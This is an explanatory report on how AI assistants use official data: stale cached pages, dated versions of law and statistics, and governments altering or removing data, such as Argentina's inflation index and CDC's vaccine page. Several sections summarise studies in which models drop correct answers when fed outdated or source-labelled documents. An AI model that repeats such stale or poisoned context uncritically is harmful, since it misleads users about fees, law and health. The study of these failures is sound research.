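An assistant that queried the council's own system could give the new price on 2 April, a week sooner. But a feed can't correct a record that staff haven't updated, and the feed doesn't help if the assistant doesn't query it.

For statistics, the first stage usually takes much longer than the others. Most PLACES figures lag by two years, partly because CDC needs census data that become available roughly a year after the health survey, according to Mendoza and colleagues.

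### How often a stored copy is wrong

A simple formula gives the share of time for which a stored copy is out of date. Suppose a fact changes at random, λ times a year on average, and somebody renews the copy every T years. When the copy is t years old, the chance that nothing has changed since is e^(−λt). The average of that chance over all ages from 0 to T is the share of time for which the copy is right. The rest is the share for which it is wrong:

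- share of time out of date = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

If a fact changes once a year on average, λ is 1. A copy renewed daily is then out of date about 0.1% of the time, a monthly copy 4% and a yearly copy 37%. When the renewal interval T is short, this share is close to λT/2, because a change falls, on average, halfway between two renewals.

The text a model learns from is already old when the model is released. If it is five months old at release and people use the model for a year, the same calculation shows that a fact that changes once a year has, on average, a 58% chance of being out of date in the model's memory.

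A daily copy is recent enough for most fees but not for share prices. *LiveSearch* (2026), a test of AI search on financial data, recalculates the correct answers every day. Over three consecutive days, the answers to 70% of its questions changed. On both the second and third days, most of the answers saved the day before no longer matched the new ones.

The formula gives every moment of the year equal weight, but official changes often fall on fixed dates, when many people ask about them. If the catalogue copied the council's prices only on the 15th of each month, it would show the old price for two weeks in April. That is about 4% of the year, close to the formula's estimate. But if 30% of the year's questions came in those two weeks, 30% of the year's answers would give the wrong price.

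Fixed dates also help because the publisher knows them in advance. The Home Office announced the new passport fee three weeks before it took effect. If a record lists both prices with their start and end dates, a copy made in March after the announcement still gives the right answer in April, and only older copies cause errors. The assistant still has to compare those dates with today's, or it may quote the new price too early.

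### How long assistants keep web pages

In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) measured the stored-copy stage in autumn 2026. They asked AI services about pages on their own websites, changed the pages and asked again. The sites' logs showed whether each answer came from a new visit or a stored copy. They also asked for public numbers that only rise, every 45 minutes for about three days, and compared the answers with the live values.

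| Service | When a changed page reached answers | Typical lag on public numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Not tested | Almost none |
| OpenAI | From about 30 minutes | About 1 hour |
| xAI | After a day or more | About 8 hours |
| Anthropic | After a day or more | About 11 hours |

Even after OpenAI's service had fetched the changed page, about 60% of its follow-up answers were still out of date. The researchers could only guess why. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic also reused stored pages for different customers, so one person's answer could depend on a copy fetched hours earlier for someone else.

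Websites can attach a Cache-Control instruction to a page, stating how long others may reuse a copy. Chen and colleagues tried 19 versions of it, and OpenAI and xAI ignored them all. In mid-October, Anthropic's service began to follow the instruction not to store a page, but it did so inconsistently on a public site. An agency therefore can't rely on this setting to get a new fee into answers sooner.

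Giving a page a new web address works better. All three services fetched an unchanged page again when the researchers added text to its address. An agency could give each version of a fee table its own address, as long as assistants can find the latest one.

Some of the public numbers in the study came from official feeds, including earthquake data from the US Geological Survey. Reading a feed with a web page tool can produce an answer that is hours old, because the tool may return a stored copy. An MCP query should avoid those copies, but the study didn't test MCP, and the MCP server may keep its own copies.

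Errors can also persist, which is a problem if a government site fails under heavy demand on the day of a change. After the researchers repaired a broken page, Anthropic's service kept reporting the fault throughout the test, which lasted up to about 11 hours. OpenAI's service did not fetch the page again for about 25 minutes, and even after it fetched the repaired version, 70% of the answers still quoted the error.

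These tests supplied each page's exact address and accessed the models through their APIs, so the delays may differ in everyday use, though the ChatGPT and Claude apps also reused pages across accounts in a smaller test. None of the services shows users how old its copy is. Anthropic's API gives developers the retrieval time and lets them request a fresh copy, but the researchers found no equivalent at OpenAI or xAI.

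### Three dates for one number

Every figure in an answer has three dates: the date it applies to, the date the publisher released it and the date the assistant fetched it. People often confuse the first two for PLACES data. CDC's *PLACES Local Data for Better Health County Data 2024 release* (2024) lists 36 measures based on the 2022 survey and four, covering blood pressure and cholesterol, based on the 2021 survey.

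In the federal pilot, ChatGPT and Gemini typically looked for 2022 figures in the 2022 release, most of which describes 2020. The user would get a real CDC number for the same county and condition, but from the first year of the pandemic. CDC advises caution when comparing 2020 estimates with those for other years.

According to CDC's *Current Release Notes* (2025), the next release, in December 2025, has 35 measures from the 2023 survey and five that CDC carried over from 2022, including short sleep. The 2024 and 2025 releases should therefore contain the same sleep estimates. An assistant that mistook the release year for the survey year might report that people's sleep had not changed between 2024 and 2025, when both estimates came from the 2022 survey.

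According to the notes, Kentucky and Pennsylvania also have no estimates based on the 2023 survey. An assistant asked about asthma in Philadelphia in 2023 should therefore answer that PLACES has no figure, but it can't know this if it reads only the release's title and publication date.

The date of retrieval matters because publishers revise old figures. In the 2020 release of PLACES, CDC revised its 2017 estimates of cholesterol screening, mostly upwards. Two people who retrieved the data before and after that release could quote different figures for the same county and year, even if both copied them correctly.

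### Revised statistics and the ALFRED archive

On 2 February 1990 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the unemployment rate for January 1990 was 5.3%. On 8 March 1996 it revised the figure to 5.4%. The St. Louis Fed's *ALFRED®* uses this example to explain its archive of earlier versions of the economic data in FRED.

The question "What was unemployment in January 1990?" therefore has two right answers. The revised 5.4% is the better estimate of how many people were out of work. But officials had the 5.3% figure in February 1990, so it is the number to use when judging a decision they made that month.

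Revisions can also turn a loss into a gain. The St. Louis Fed notes that official figures did not show US employment rising in January 2008 until the version released on 4 February 2011. An assistant that answered from the official data before then would not have reported a gain.

ALFRED started in 2006. It keeps the previous version of a series whenever FRED updates it, as the St. Louis Fed's *FRASER turns 20* (2024) explains. Software can request old and new versions from the same web addresses, using `realtime_start` and `realtime_end` to specify the period in which the figures were the latest available. If a request omits these settings, the system uses today's date.

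That default suits most people, who want the best current estimate, according to the St. Louis Fed's *FRED® versus ALFRED®*. But an assistant that keeps it will give the current estimate even to someone who asks what the government believed in 1990.

The archive also helps to explain errors. The St. Louis Fed's *What can ALFRED do for you?* describes how an index of economic policy uncertainty showed a 300% spike on 6 January 2021, which its publisher corrected the next day. If an assistant had reported the spike that day, anyone checking the current series later would think the assistant had made up the number. The stored version would show that the mistake was in the source.

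Old versions are much harder to recover once an agency has overwritten them. May's *Preserving Economic History with FRED & ALFRED* describes how statistical agencies used to issue a press release, update their data and overwrite the old figures because storage was too expensive. Interns and analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis had to reconstruct older data points. Storage is now cheap, so an agency that starts a feed today has little reason to overwrite anything. Some agencies still don't offer earlier versions on their websites.

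### Old versions of the law

Most users don't need the old figure once a statistics office revises an estimate, but they may need an old version of a law because it often still governs what happened while it was in force. The UK's legislation.gov.uk therefore lets readers view many laws as they stood on a chosen date. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, has a similar feature.

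A law can also have more than one date. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), a paper on legal search, distinguishes *valid time*, when a rule has legal effect, from *transaction time*, when the official system recorded it. A court ruling that changes what a rule means, such as the one on Pennsylvania's mail ballots, would need its own dated entry.

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested models on 312 questions about German law whose answers depended on the date. In one, a tenant emails an objection to an eviction in February 2025. The objection is valid because the law had accepted emails since 1 January. Before that, the tenant would have needed a signed letter. In another, a police officer orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking a judge. The order was unlawful then, but would have been lawful after a change in August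 2017.

The researchers compared models working from memory, models with web search, and models that received only the versions of statutes in force on the date in the question. The table shows how often the final conclusion was right, excluding a third set of questions that combined several provisions. Ranges show the results from two methods of finding the relevant paragraphs.

| Model | Law that applied | Memory | Web search | Dated statutes |
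|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Newer than the training data | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Newer than the training data | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | An older version | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | An older version | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | An older version | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |

Many of the questions had yes-or-no answers, so a model could be right by luck. ChatGPT-5.1 with web search reached the right conclusion 47% of the time but fully applied the right version of the law in only 17% of its answers. With dated statutes, that rose to between 73% and 75%.

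Web search also scored 0.20 to 0.24 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, for events before late October 2014 than for later ones. Prior and colleagues think search tools favour recent pages and so return the current law even for a question about the past.

The test probably overstates how much dated statutes would help the public. Every question included a date that simple software could find, while a real tenant might write "last month" or leave the date out. The instructions for the memory-only test also told models to rely on the legal texts provided, although there were none, and to decline if they lacked information. Some models declined, which lowered their scores.

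Filtering by date won't always select the right law. The applicable version generally depends on when the events took place, but *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) points out that a newer rule sometimes covers earlier events, for example to fill a gap in the old law. A record of a legal change should therefore include any rules about which cases the change covers.

Germany has no official machine-readable archive of past statutes, so the researchers used buzer.de, a private website. A government that wants assistants to get past law right could start by publishing the complete text of each version, because it is risky to have an assistant reconstruct the text from a list of amendments. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which models reproduced the amended text exactly in only 50% of cases with a single amendment and 21% of cases with a series of amendments.

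### What models do with an outdated source

An assistant may find an old page even when a newer one exists, and models often accept outdated information too readily. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and online platform rules in which the correct answer had changed. They first checked that a model could answer a question correctly by itself, then gave it one outdated document and asked again.

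On medical questions with neutral wording, Llama abandoned 30% of its correct answers and Qwen 37%. With a prompt to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, probably under a similar instruction, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. Developers who tell an assistant to rely on its sources over its memory therefore need to make sure the sources are current.

Adding the current document doesn't fully solve the problem. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave three open models passages from current and earlier versions of Wikipedia. Performance fell by at least 20% when an outdated passage accompanied the current one, even though the passages carried the dates of their last changes and the prompt told the models to prefer the newest information.

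Ahmed and colleagues found that stating when advice stops applying helps much more. They showed models the same old document but changed the date of the question, so that the advice was still valid on one date and obsolete on the other. Dates alone made little difference. When the text also included this statement, Qwen2.5 72B gave the right answer for both dates in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47, or in all 50 when the information was in a table. Smaller models improved less.

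A record of the old permit price should therefore include "valid until 31 March" as well as its publication date. The models in that experiment date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at working out when a document has expired. But adding an end date takes almost no work, and it helps ordinary software too.

Developers can also rank newer documents higher before passing them to the model. In the same study, this reduced the errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top. Some old documents are still in force, so a document's age is a less reliable guide than a stated end date.

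### Expiry times and corrections

An emergency warning in the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) has fields for when it takes effect and when it expires. If a flood warning expires at 18:00, an app can remove it then without contacting the publisher. But the expiry field is optional, and if an authority leaves it empty, each recipient decides how long to show the alert.

An expiry time on a warning doesn't help an assistant that never received the warning. Suppose an assistant saves a page at noon that reads "no warnings in force", and the authority issues a flood warning at 13:00. The saved page contains no alert, so nothing in it expires. With a lag of eight or eleven hours, as Chen and colleagues measured, the assistant could tell people all afternoon that they were safe. Warning feeds should put a short time limit on every reply, including those that contain no warnings, and assistants should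 decline to answer once that limit has passed.

People who have already received an answer are harder to reach. Someone told on 20 March that a permit cost £80 got the right answer, but it will be out of date if they pay on 3 April. The assistant could have prevented this by saying when that price would end. If the council had mistakenly published £8, the answer would have been wrong from the start, and the person would need a correction.

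In CAP, each update or cancellation identifies the alert it replaces, so an app can find the original and change or remove it. A feed of fees could do the same with version numbers. USAFacts recommends that agencies with frequently changing data offer webhooks, which are messages a publisher's system sends automatically when something changes.

The agency can't pass a correction on to users itself, because it doesn't know who they are. Its log may show a single visit from an AI service that then used the page to answer hundreds of people. If the assistant's company had logged the dataset and version used for each answer, it could find the chats that used the faulty record and add a notice to them.

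That would require the company to keep a searchable record of who asked about which benefit or illness. A more private method is to store the receipt with the chat and check it against the feed when the user reopens the chat. But this misses anyone who never reopens it.

Mendoza and colleagues leave open who should correct an inaccurate MCP server and how to alert its users. An agency and an AI company could settle this in advance by agreeing which errors justify a direct message. A wrong voting deadline probably would, but a small revision to last year's unemployment rate would not.

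## What happens when a government alters, removes or distorts its data?

A correction only works if the publisher wants people to have the right figure, and sometimes a government doesn't. It may publish a false number, stop collecting one that embarrasses it, or rewrite its advice to contradict the evidence. A feed would then carry the change to every connected assistant at once, under an official label.

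A government can also alter, remove or distort data on its web pages, but a reader who finds a page through a search engine usually sees other results next to it, such as news reports or another agency's advice. A feed returns one value, which the assistant puts in a sentence. The assistant could check other sources, but avoiding the open web is much of the reason for using a feed. A change to a feed may also be harder for outsiders to prove. Internet archives copy web pages but rarely save replies to database queries, so there may be no earlier copy for comparison.

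Changes are much easier to detect in a feed than in thousands of pages of prose, because a university could download the whole dataset every night and have a program list each value that had changed. But this only works if somebody starts the downloads before the interference begins.

### Argentina's inflation figures, 2007 to 2015

Argentina's consumer price index is the best-documented case of a government publishing false statistics for years. In early 2007 the government removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the index at INDEC, the national statistics institute. Guillermo Moreno, the official in charge of domestic trade, had been pressing her team over its methods and for confidential details of the shops it surveyed. In most of the following years, INDEC reported inflation of around 10% a year, while private economists usually estimated more than 20%.

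The economist Alberto Cavallo checked Argentina's official inflation rate against data that the government did not control. For *Online and official price indexes* (2013), he used software to collect prices from the website of the largest supermarket in each of five countries between October 2007 and March 2011. Inflation calculated from these prices was close to the official rate in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, but nearly three times the official rate in Argentina. The close match in the other four countries makes it unlikely that supermarket websites simply exaggerate inflation.

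An error in a yearly rate compounds over time. Suppose a government reports 8% inflation a year when prices are actually rising by 22%. After five years, goods that cost 100 pesos would cost 147 pesos at the official rate (100 × 1.08⁵), but their real price would be 270 (100 × 1.22⁵). Anyone who used the official index to adjust a pension or a rent would set it far too low, and an assistant that used it to work out what an old salary is worth today would make the same error.

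The government defended its index and accused private forecasters of using unsound methods. In 2011 it fined several consultancies 500,000 pesos each for publishing their own estimates. Opposition members of Congress, who had parliamentary immunity, then began announcing the average of the private estimates every month. In February 2012 *The Economist* stopped printing the official figure and switched to one from PriceStats, a company that grew out of Cavallo's research. A year later the International Monetary Fund (IMF) censured Argentina over its data.

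The interference ended after a new government took office in December 2015. The government suspended the index and referred people to figures from the city of Buenos Aires and the province of San Luis while INDEC rebuilt its own. INDEC published a new index in June 2016, and the IMF lifted its censure that November.

Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia found in *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (2016) that Argentine households used the official INDEC inflation rate but adjusted it for the bias they expected. They could do that because newspapers also printed unofficial estimates. An assistant that gave only the official rate would have left its users without that comparison.

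### The dismissal of the US labor statistics commissioner

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its figures for May and June by a total of 258,000. Within hours President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed without evidence that she had rigged the numbers to make him look bad. The bureau revises its monthly figures because many employers answer its survey late. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same job in his first term, called the dismissal groundless and explained that the commissioner doesn't see the numbers until the staff have finished them.

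There is no sign that the dismissal changed the data. The next report, under an acting commissioner, was worse for the president. It showed 22,000 new jobs in August and turned June's small gain into a loss of 13,000. On 9 September the bureau published its yearly comparison with employers' tax records, which suggested that it had overstated job growth by 911,000 in the year to March 2025. The White House took this as proof that Trump had been right about the bureau. The error was large, but the bureau found it through a routine check and published it, which someone rigging the numbers would be unlikely to do. Trump nominated E. J. Antoni, a critic of the bureau from the conservative Heritage Foundation, to replace McEntarfer, but withdrew the nomination on 30 September.

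The harm so far is mostly to trust. Future commissioners will know that an unwelcome number can get them fired, and the public has more reason to see an ordinary revision as tampering. If an assistant gives a figure for June when asked in July, and a much lower one when asked in August, it will add to the suspicion unless it explains the revision.

### US datasets that ended or lost categories

A government can also stop producing data without falsifying any. The Federal Data Terminations Tracker records the US federal data that agencies have ended or cut since January 2025. In the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do We Track Terminations of Federal Data?*, the tracker's team counts 28 ended data products as of July 2026. News reports often give a figure of 3,000 datasets, which comes from a counter on data.gov that can change by thousands when agencies reorganise their files.

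Newsjunkie's *Disaggregating federal dataset terminations from data-element removals* (2026) counts, among the tracker's entries, 38 endings, two of which were only proposed at the time. In most cases the old data stayed online. The last column below is an inference about what an assistant would get from a feed of the same data.

| What happened | Datasets | What a feed would probably return |
|---|---|---|
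| A recurring series stopped, but earlier data remain | 22 | The last published figure, older every year |
| Part of a continuing system stopped | 5 | Everything except that part |
| The agency took down a tool or portal | 4 | Nothing, if the feed depended on it |
| The agency withheld or did not release the data | 4 | The last release, if there was one |
| The agency proposed to end the data | 2 | Current figures, for now |
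| A pilot ended before regular collection began | 1 | Pilot results, if the agency published them |

The discontinued series in the first row are the most likely to mislead AI assistants, because the figures are genuine and the feed still works, but nothing indicates that no newer figures will follow. Thirteen of these series had existed for at least 20 years. A field giving the date and reason a series ended would prevent an assistant from presenting its last value as current.

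Another 337 datasets continued but lost some of their content. Newsjunkie attributes 74% of these removals to a January 2025 executive order that told agencies to stop collecting data on gender identity. A health survey that no longer includes a gender identity question can still give a correct national average, but it can't show whether transgender people are in better or worse health than everyone else.

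Agencies gave various reasons for ending datasets. The Department of Agriculture called its yearly survey of food security "redundant". The Bureau of Economic Analysis stopped publishing GDP for metropolitan areas because doing so meant withholding more county data to protect privacy, and it released a tool for estimating the metropolitan figures from county data. The Federation of American Scientists considers that change routine, the kind that happens under every president. Denice Ross, a former US chief data scientist who now works for the federation, sees a political pattern in the rest. In Marketplace's *Federal data has been disappearing under Trump* (2025), she calls it a "targeted, surgical removal" of data that don't match the administration's priorities. The executive order makes this hard to dispute for data on gender identity, but motive is harder to establish for a survey that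 an agency ended to save money.

Some of the data has been restored, at least in part. A court ordered the return of CDC's Social Vulnerability Index, which ranks places by how badly a disaster might affect their residents, but CDC no longer updates it. The Household Pulse Survey's old gender identity data was back by May 2026, but the survey no longer includes the question. Ross said in FedScoop's *Meet the former U.S. data chief taking the ‘Lorax’ approach* (2026) that the loss of federal staff may be the hardest damage to repair.

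Changing a definition can have as much effect as removing a dataset. *Inside Commerce efforts to break data siloes and improve integrity* (Robles, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a Commerce Department official encouraged the public to comment on a proposed overhaul of the census. The overhaul would drop questions about race and change who counts as living in the United States. If the government adopted it, the official population of a place like Suitland, Maryland, could change without anyone moving, and a feed that returned only the total would not show why.

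### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

Until 19 November 2025, CDC's page on autism and vaccines said studies had shown "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder", according to CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*. In its new text, CDC called the claim that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies had not ruled out the possibility that they do. *CDC quietly changes vaccine and autism stance after years of controversy* (Rudy, 2025) reported that CDC also accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported a link.

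The new argument relies on a standard of proof that no study can meet. Research can show that any effect must be smaller than a certain size, but it can't rule out even the tiniest effect. By that standard, a health agency could never call anything safe. Large studies in several countries have looked for a link between vaccines and autism and found none.

The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees CDC, said it was updating the site to reflect "gold standard, evidence-based science". But the page cited no new research, and CDC scientists had not known about the change, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines* reports that, according to CDC officials, political appointees made the change without consulting the relevant staff. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the New York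 Times that he had ordered the change himself, according to an article reprinted by POZ, a magazine about HIV.

The page kept its old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", with an asterisk. According to KFF Health News, the rest of the page contradicted the heading, and a note explained that it remained only because of an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy, who had voted to confirm Kennedy. A person reading the whole page would notice the contradiction, but an assistant that received only one passage might get either position.

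Kennedy's own research had still not produced evidence of a link between vaccines and autism in August 2026, nine months after the change, according to *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026). By then the president had publicly blamed vaccines for a rise in autism and ordered changes to the childhood vaccine schedule.

### Do assistants repeat altered official statements?

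Nobody seems to have tested systematically whether assistants repeat the new CDC text. The closest evidence is an informal test by a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) reports that ChatGPT answered that the best available evidence shows the vaccine does not cause autism. ChatGPT cited CDC for the recommended two doses but did not repeat the agency's new position on autism. It is unclear whether it had read the altered page, and a few questions to one assistant can't show how often the result would hold.

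America.gov is a harder test because it promises answers only from official sources, which on health include agencies that Kennedy runs. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects and got both right and wrong answers. On the day the site launched, Kennedy predicted that AI would free patients from "medical tyranny" by giving them a better-informed second opinion than any doctor could. But an assistant limited to his department's pages can hardly give patients an independent check on the advice published there.

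Official records can also contradict the government that holds them. The Straits Times reported that when users asked America.gov about Trump's claim that inflation under Joe Biden was the worst ever, the site contradicted it with BLS price data. That answer depended on BLS having recorded prices honestly for decades. If the government had altered the index, the assistant would have repeated the false figure just as confidently.

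NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested AI assistants with questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. But the chatbots could draw on other reporting about the stories, and nobody had told them to treat the foreign governments as authoritative.

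To see whether an official label alone persuades a model, researchers need facts that it can't already know. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, made 7,440 pairs of tables about invented people, places, products and other things. The two tables in a pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between them. The researchers measured how much its choice shifted when each table named a source:

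- source preference = P(first answer, with sources named) − P(first answer, without sources)

P is the probability that the model assigns to an answer. For example, if a model assigned the first table's date a probability of 50%, and this rose to 65% when that table came from a government registry and the other from a social media user, the preference would be 15 percentage points.

All 13 open models tested had a consistent order of preference. In the overall ranking, governments came first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. When the researchers allowed the models to reply that the question couldn't be answered, most still usually chose one of the two versions. However, repeating the less credible source's version could reverse the preference. This is a poor safeguard against a dishonest government, because repetition could override an honest minority just as easily.

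A medical study of 20 models also found that they accepted false advice more often when it appeared in realistic hospital discharge notes than in social media conversations, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *AI regularly passes on misinformation because it relies more on the source* (2026). Mahmud Omar, one of the researchers, told Live Science that models judge whether a statement sounds like something a trustworthy source would write. The models became more sceptical when the text claimed a senior doctor endorsed the advice.

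Together these results suggest that models resist an altered official statement best when their training text contains plenty of evidence against it, as it does for vaccines and autism. The training text wouldn't contain such evidence about a new unemployment rate, so if BLS published a false one tomorrow, an assistant would have little to compare it with unless it looked for other measures.

### Which safeguards would have helped?

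**Legal independence** is the obvious protection for statistics. INDEC came under the economy ministry, and the government could replace its staff. A law that kept ministers out of appointments and methods would at least have made it harder to remove Bevacqua. The United States had more legal protection. The BLS commissioner serves a four-year term, and a 2024 federal regulation requires departments to let their statistical agencies work free of political influence. Neither stopped the president from dismissing McEntarfer. But career staff kept producing the figures by published methods, and that continuity may be the main benefit of such rules.

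Making statisticians independent would not have protected the CDC page, because the page contains health advice, which a statistical office doesn't write. Independence also doesn't stop a department from cutting a survey's funding.

The UN's ten Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics set out what independence should achieve. The UN Statistical Commission adopted them in 1994, and the General Assembly endorsed them in January 2014. They call for impartial statistics, methods chosen on professional grounds, and open information about sources and methods. They also entitle statistical agencies to comment publicly when people misuse their figures. The principles were in place throughout Argentina's nine years of false inflation rates, but no institution could enforce them. The IMF had more leverage because its members must supply it with accurate data, but it took six years to formally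 censure Argentina.

**Outside archives** have kept the CDC page's earlier wording easy to find. Occidental College Library directs readers to two of the main tools for recovering US government information, the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine and the Data Rescue Project's list of saved datasets. But archives have gaps. The Bureau of Prisons stopped reporting inmates' gender identity overnight, and the data report had not been archived, so the Federation of American Scientists could not compare the versions before and after. A feed's publisher could reduce this risk by offering complete, dated downloads and inviting libraries in other countries to store them.

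An archive preserves old figures but cannot add new ones. Continuing a series takes expertise and money, and the underlying data have to be public. Climate Central, a non-profit, rebuilt a federal record of weather disasters that each cost at least $1 billion, after hiring the government researcher behind it. The federation worries that the rebuilt record will carry less weight without the government's name. Nobody outside government can rebuild the National Law Enforcement Accountability Database, because it depended on misconduct records held inside federal agencies.

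**Public change logs** would help most with unannounced removals. BLS and the Bureau of Economic Analysis already list the series they discontinue. US law generally requires agencies to give public notice before changing a survey or form, but not before ending one unless a regulation requires the data. It usually requires no notice for satellite and sensor data. The tracker's team therefore has to rely partly on tips from people who notice missing data.

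An agency that wants to hide a change can also leave it out of its log. One remedy is for each entry to include a hash of the previous entry. Altering an old entry would then change its hash and break the chain, and anyone with an earlier copy could prove the change. Even a perfect log would not have exposed Argentina's inflation rates as false, because INDEC could have logged each one exactly as it was published. A digital signature doesn't show that a figure is true either.

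**Independent measures** are the only safeguard here that directly exposed a false number. Cavallo could check Argentina's inflation because anyone can look up the prices of goods such as milk. Air pollution can also be measured independently. American embassies published their own readings in foreign cities, which gave residents an unbiased figure to compare with local officials' figures. The Federation of American Scientists cites research that found fine particle pollution fell substantially as a result. The US government stopped publishing the readings in 2025.

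Jobs are harder to measure independently. ADP, a company that processes payrolls, publishes a monthly estimate of private employment in the United States, but it adjusts its figures each year to match official counts. Comparing the two would probably reveal a sudden false number from BLS, but over time an error in the official counts could enter ADP's figures too. Official figures on adult health in a single county may have no independent measure to check them against.

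A feed can make comparison easier by publishing its methods and as much of the underlying data as privacy allows. An assistant can help by giving an independent figure alongside a disputed official one. For Argentina, it could have reported INDEC's inflation rate, added that private estimates were more than twice as high, and, once the IMF had censured the country in 2013, mentioned that too. This would have told users much more than either figure alone. Requiring assistants to do this would raise the question of who decides which sources count.

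Official judgements, such as health advice, can't be checked against a single measurement, so the closest check is to compare them with the views of other competent bodies. For vaccines, these include the World Health Organization, other countries' health agencies and professional associations of doctors. These bodies can also be wrong, and they sometimes disagree for good reasons, as with national limits on lead in workers' blood. A record of a judgement should therefore name the body that made it, cite the evidence and keep the previous version. An assistant could then report that CDC had reversed its position and had cited no new research.

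### Why facts that a government sets are different

If the British government raised the passport fee to £150 for purely political reasons and passed the necessary regulations, a feed that returned £150 would be correct. People might object to the policy, but the data would not be distorted.

A government can still misreport its own rules. A benefits office might tell people that a payment has ended while the law still entitles them to it. Comparing the record with the law would expose this, and a court can order the office to pay. The useful safeguards are the published text of the law, a link to it from each record, and copies of earlier versions kept outside the government, so that an office can't quietly backdate a deadline and then reject people for missing it. Legal independence for statisticians would not help with this problem.

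## Who should decide which sources count as authoritative?

After the CDC rewrote its page on vaccines and autism, the page was still an official source, so an assistant designed to put official sources first might well have repeated the new text. AI companies now mostly decide how much priority official sources get, but governments could take over part of that decision by approving sources, writing conditions into contracts or passing laws.

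The table lists five possible arrangements, from weakest to strongest.

| Arrangement | Who gains power | Who can appeal | What happens to dissenting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government publishes and nobody has to use the data | Almost nobody | Anyone can ask the agency for a correction | It stays as easy to find as before |
| A public registry lists vetted servers | Whoever approves the entries | Rejected builders, if the registry offers a review | It stays online, but assistants may not look there |
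| AI companies prefer certain sources | The companies | Users and publishers can complain to the company | The company decides, though users can switch assistants |
| Public purchasers require it | Officials who write and enforce contracts | The vendor, but rarely the people who read the answers | Vendors may leave it out to keep a contract |
| The law requires it | Legislators and regulators | Anyone with access to an independent court | It may become illegal to show |

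### Publishing without any obligation

India's statistics ministry and the St. Louis Fed offer data feeds that AI companies can ignore, so the publishers gain influence only if the data are useful.

The Information Quality Act, which Congress passed in 2000, requires US federal agencies to let people request corrections to information they think is false, and to appeal within the agency if refused. But the agency judges its own work, and courts have generally refused to review the outcome. Critics can still publish a better figure, which an AI assistant is free to use.

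The same freedom let ChatGPT rely on one man's largely AI-generated website to identify a Georgia voter's congressional district. Stronger arrangements try to prevent such mistakes by giving someone the power to choose which sources count as authoritative.

### A registry of approved servers

Mendoza and colleagues propose a federal registry of MCP servers. An assistant's app would search the registry for servers that match the user's question. The registry would return each server's tools and address, and the app would then connect directly. Users would no longer have to find and install servers themselves.

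The team also suggests a "registry of registries". Each agency would keep its own list of servers and manage access to them, and a central registry would combine the lists so that AI companies could search them all in one place. This arrangement is meant to avoid a central bottleneck. The proposed hosts are Data.gov, the national data catalogue, and the federal cybersecurity agency, which runs the .gov domain.

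Agencies might have to test a server's accuracy, publish the results and pass a security review before the registry listed it. A central team would approve new servers. If assistants searched only the registry, most users would never come across a server that this team had rejected.

Mendoza and colleagues ask who should decide which servers are "trusted" and whether a central authority should certify them, but they don't answer either question or describe how a rejected builder could appeal. An agency that controls its own list could include a server that returns altered data, but a central team that can overrule agencies could also exclude a server for political reasons. Both proposed hosts are in the executive branch, while the Government Publishing Office, which already has a server for federal laws, is in the legislative branch.

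A registry that certified only who runs each server would need much less judgement. The .gov domain already works like this, since nobody vouches for what the sites publish. The registry could show test results next to each entry and publicly record the reason for every removal, so that outsiders would notice if a server for an inconvenient dataset disappeared.

### Company choice and YouTube's health labels

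AI companies already choose sources, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they partnered with Democracy Works for voting information. YouTube has been choosing health sources for longer, and researchers have studied some of the results.

In July 2021 YouTube announced that it would label health videos from authoritative sources and display some of them more prominently, according to The Star's *YouTube revamps health videos as Biden chides social media* (2021). A panel of six experts had drawn up the principles for identifying these sources for the US National Academy of Medicine, with $100,000 from YouTube. The panel wanted sources to rely on the best evidence, limit conflicts of interest and disclose their errors, as Scientific American's *YouTube's Plan to Showcase Credible Health Information Is Flawed, Experts Warn* explains.

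YouTube started with organisations that others had already vetted, such as accredited hospitals, medical journals and government bodies, rather than judging each video against these principles. It later let licensed health professionals apply. Digital Health's *YouTube feature to help users find credible health information online* (2022) reported that, in Britain, only health organisations with "government accountability" could qualify at first. National Health Service bodies certify themselves against the service's own standard.

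YouTube's label depends on who runs the channel, so it covers whatever that channel publishes. The CDC would presumably still qualify after changing its vaccine page. YouTube says anyone who thinks a label is wrong or missing can send feedback, but its rules don't mention an appeal to anyone outside the company.

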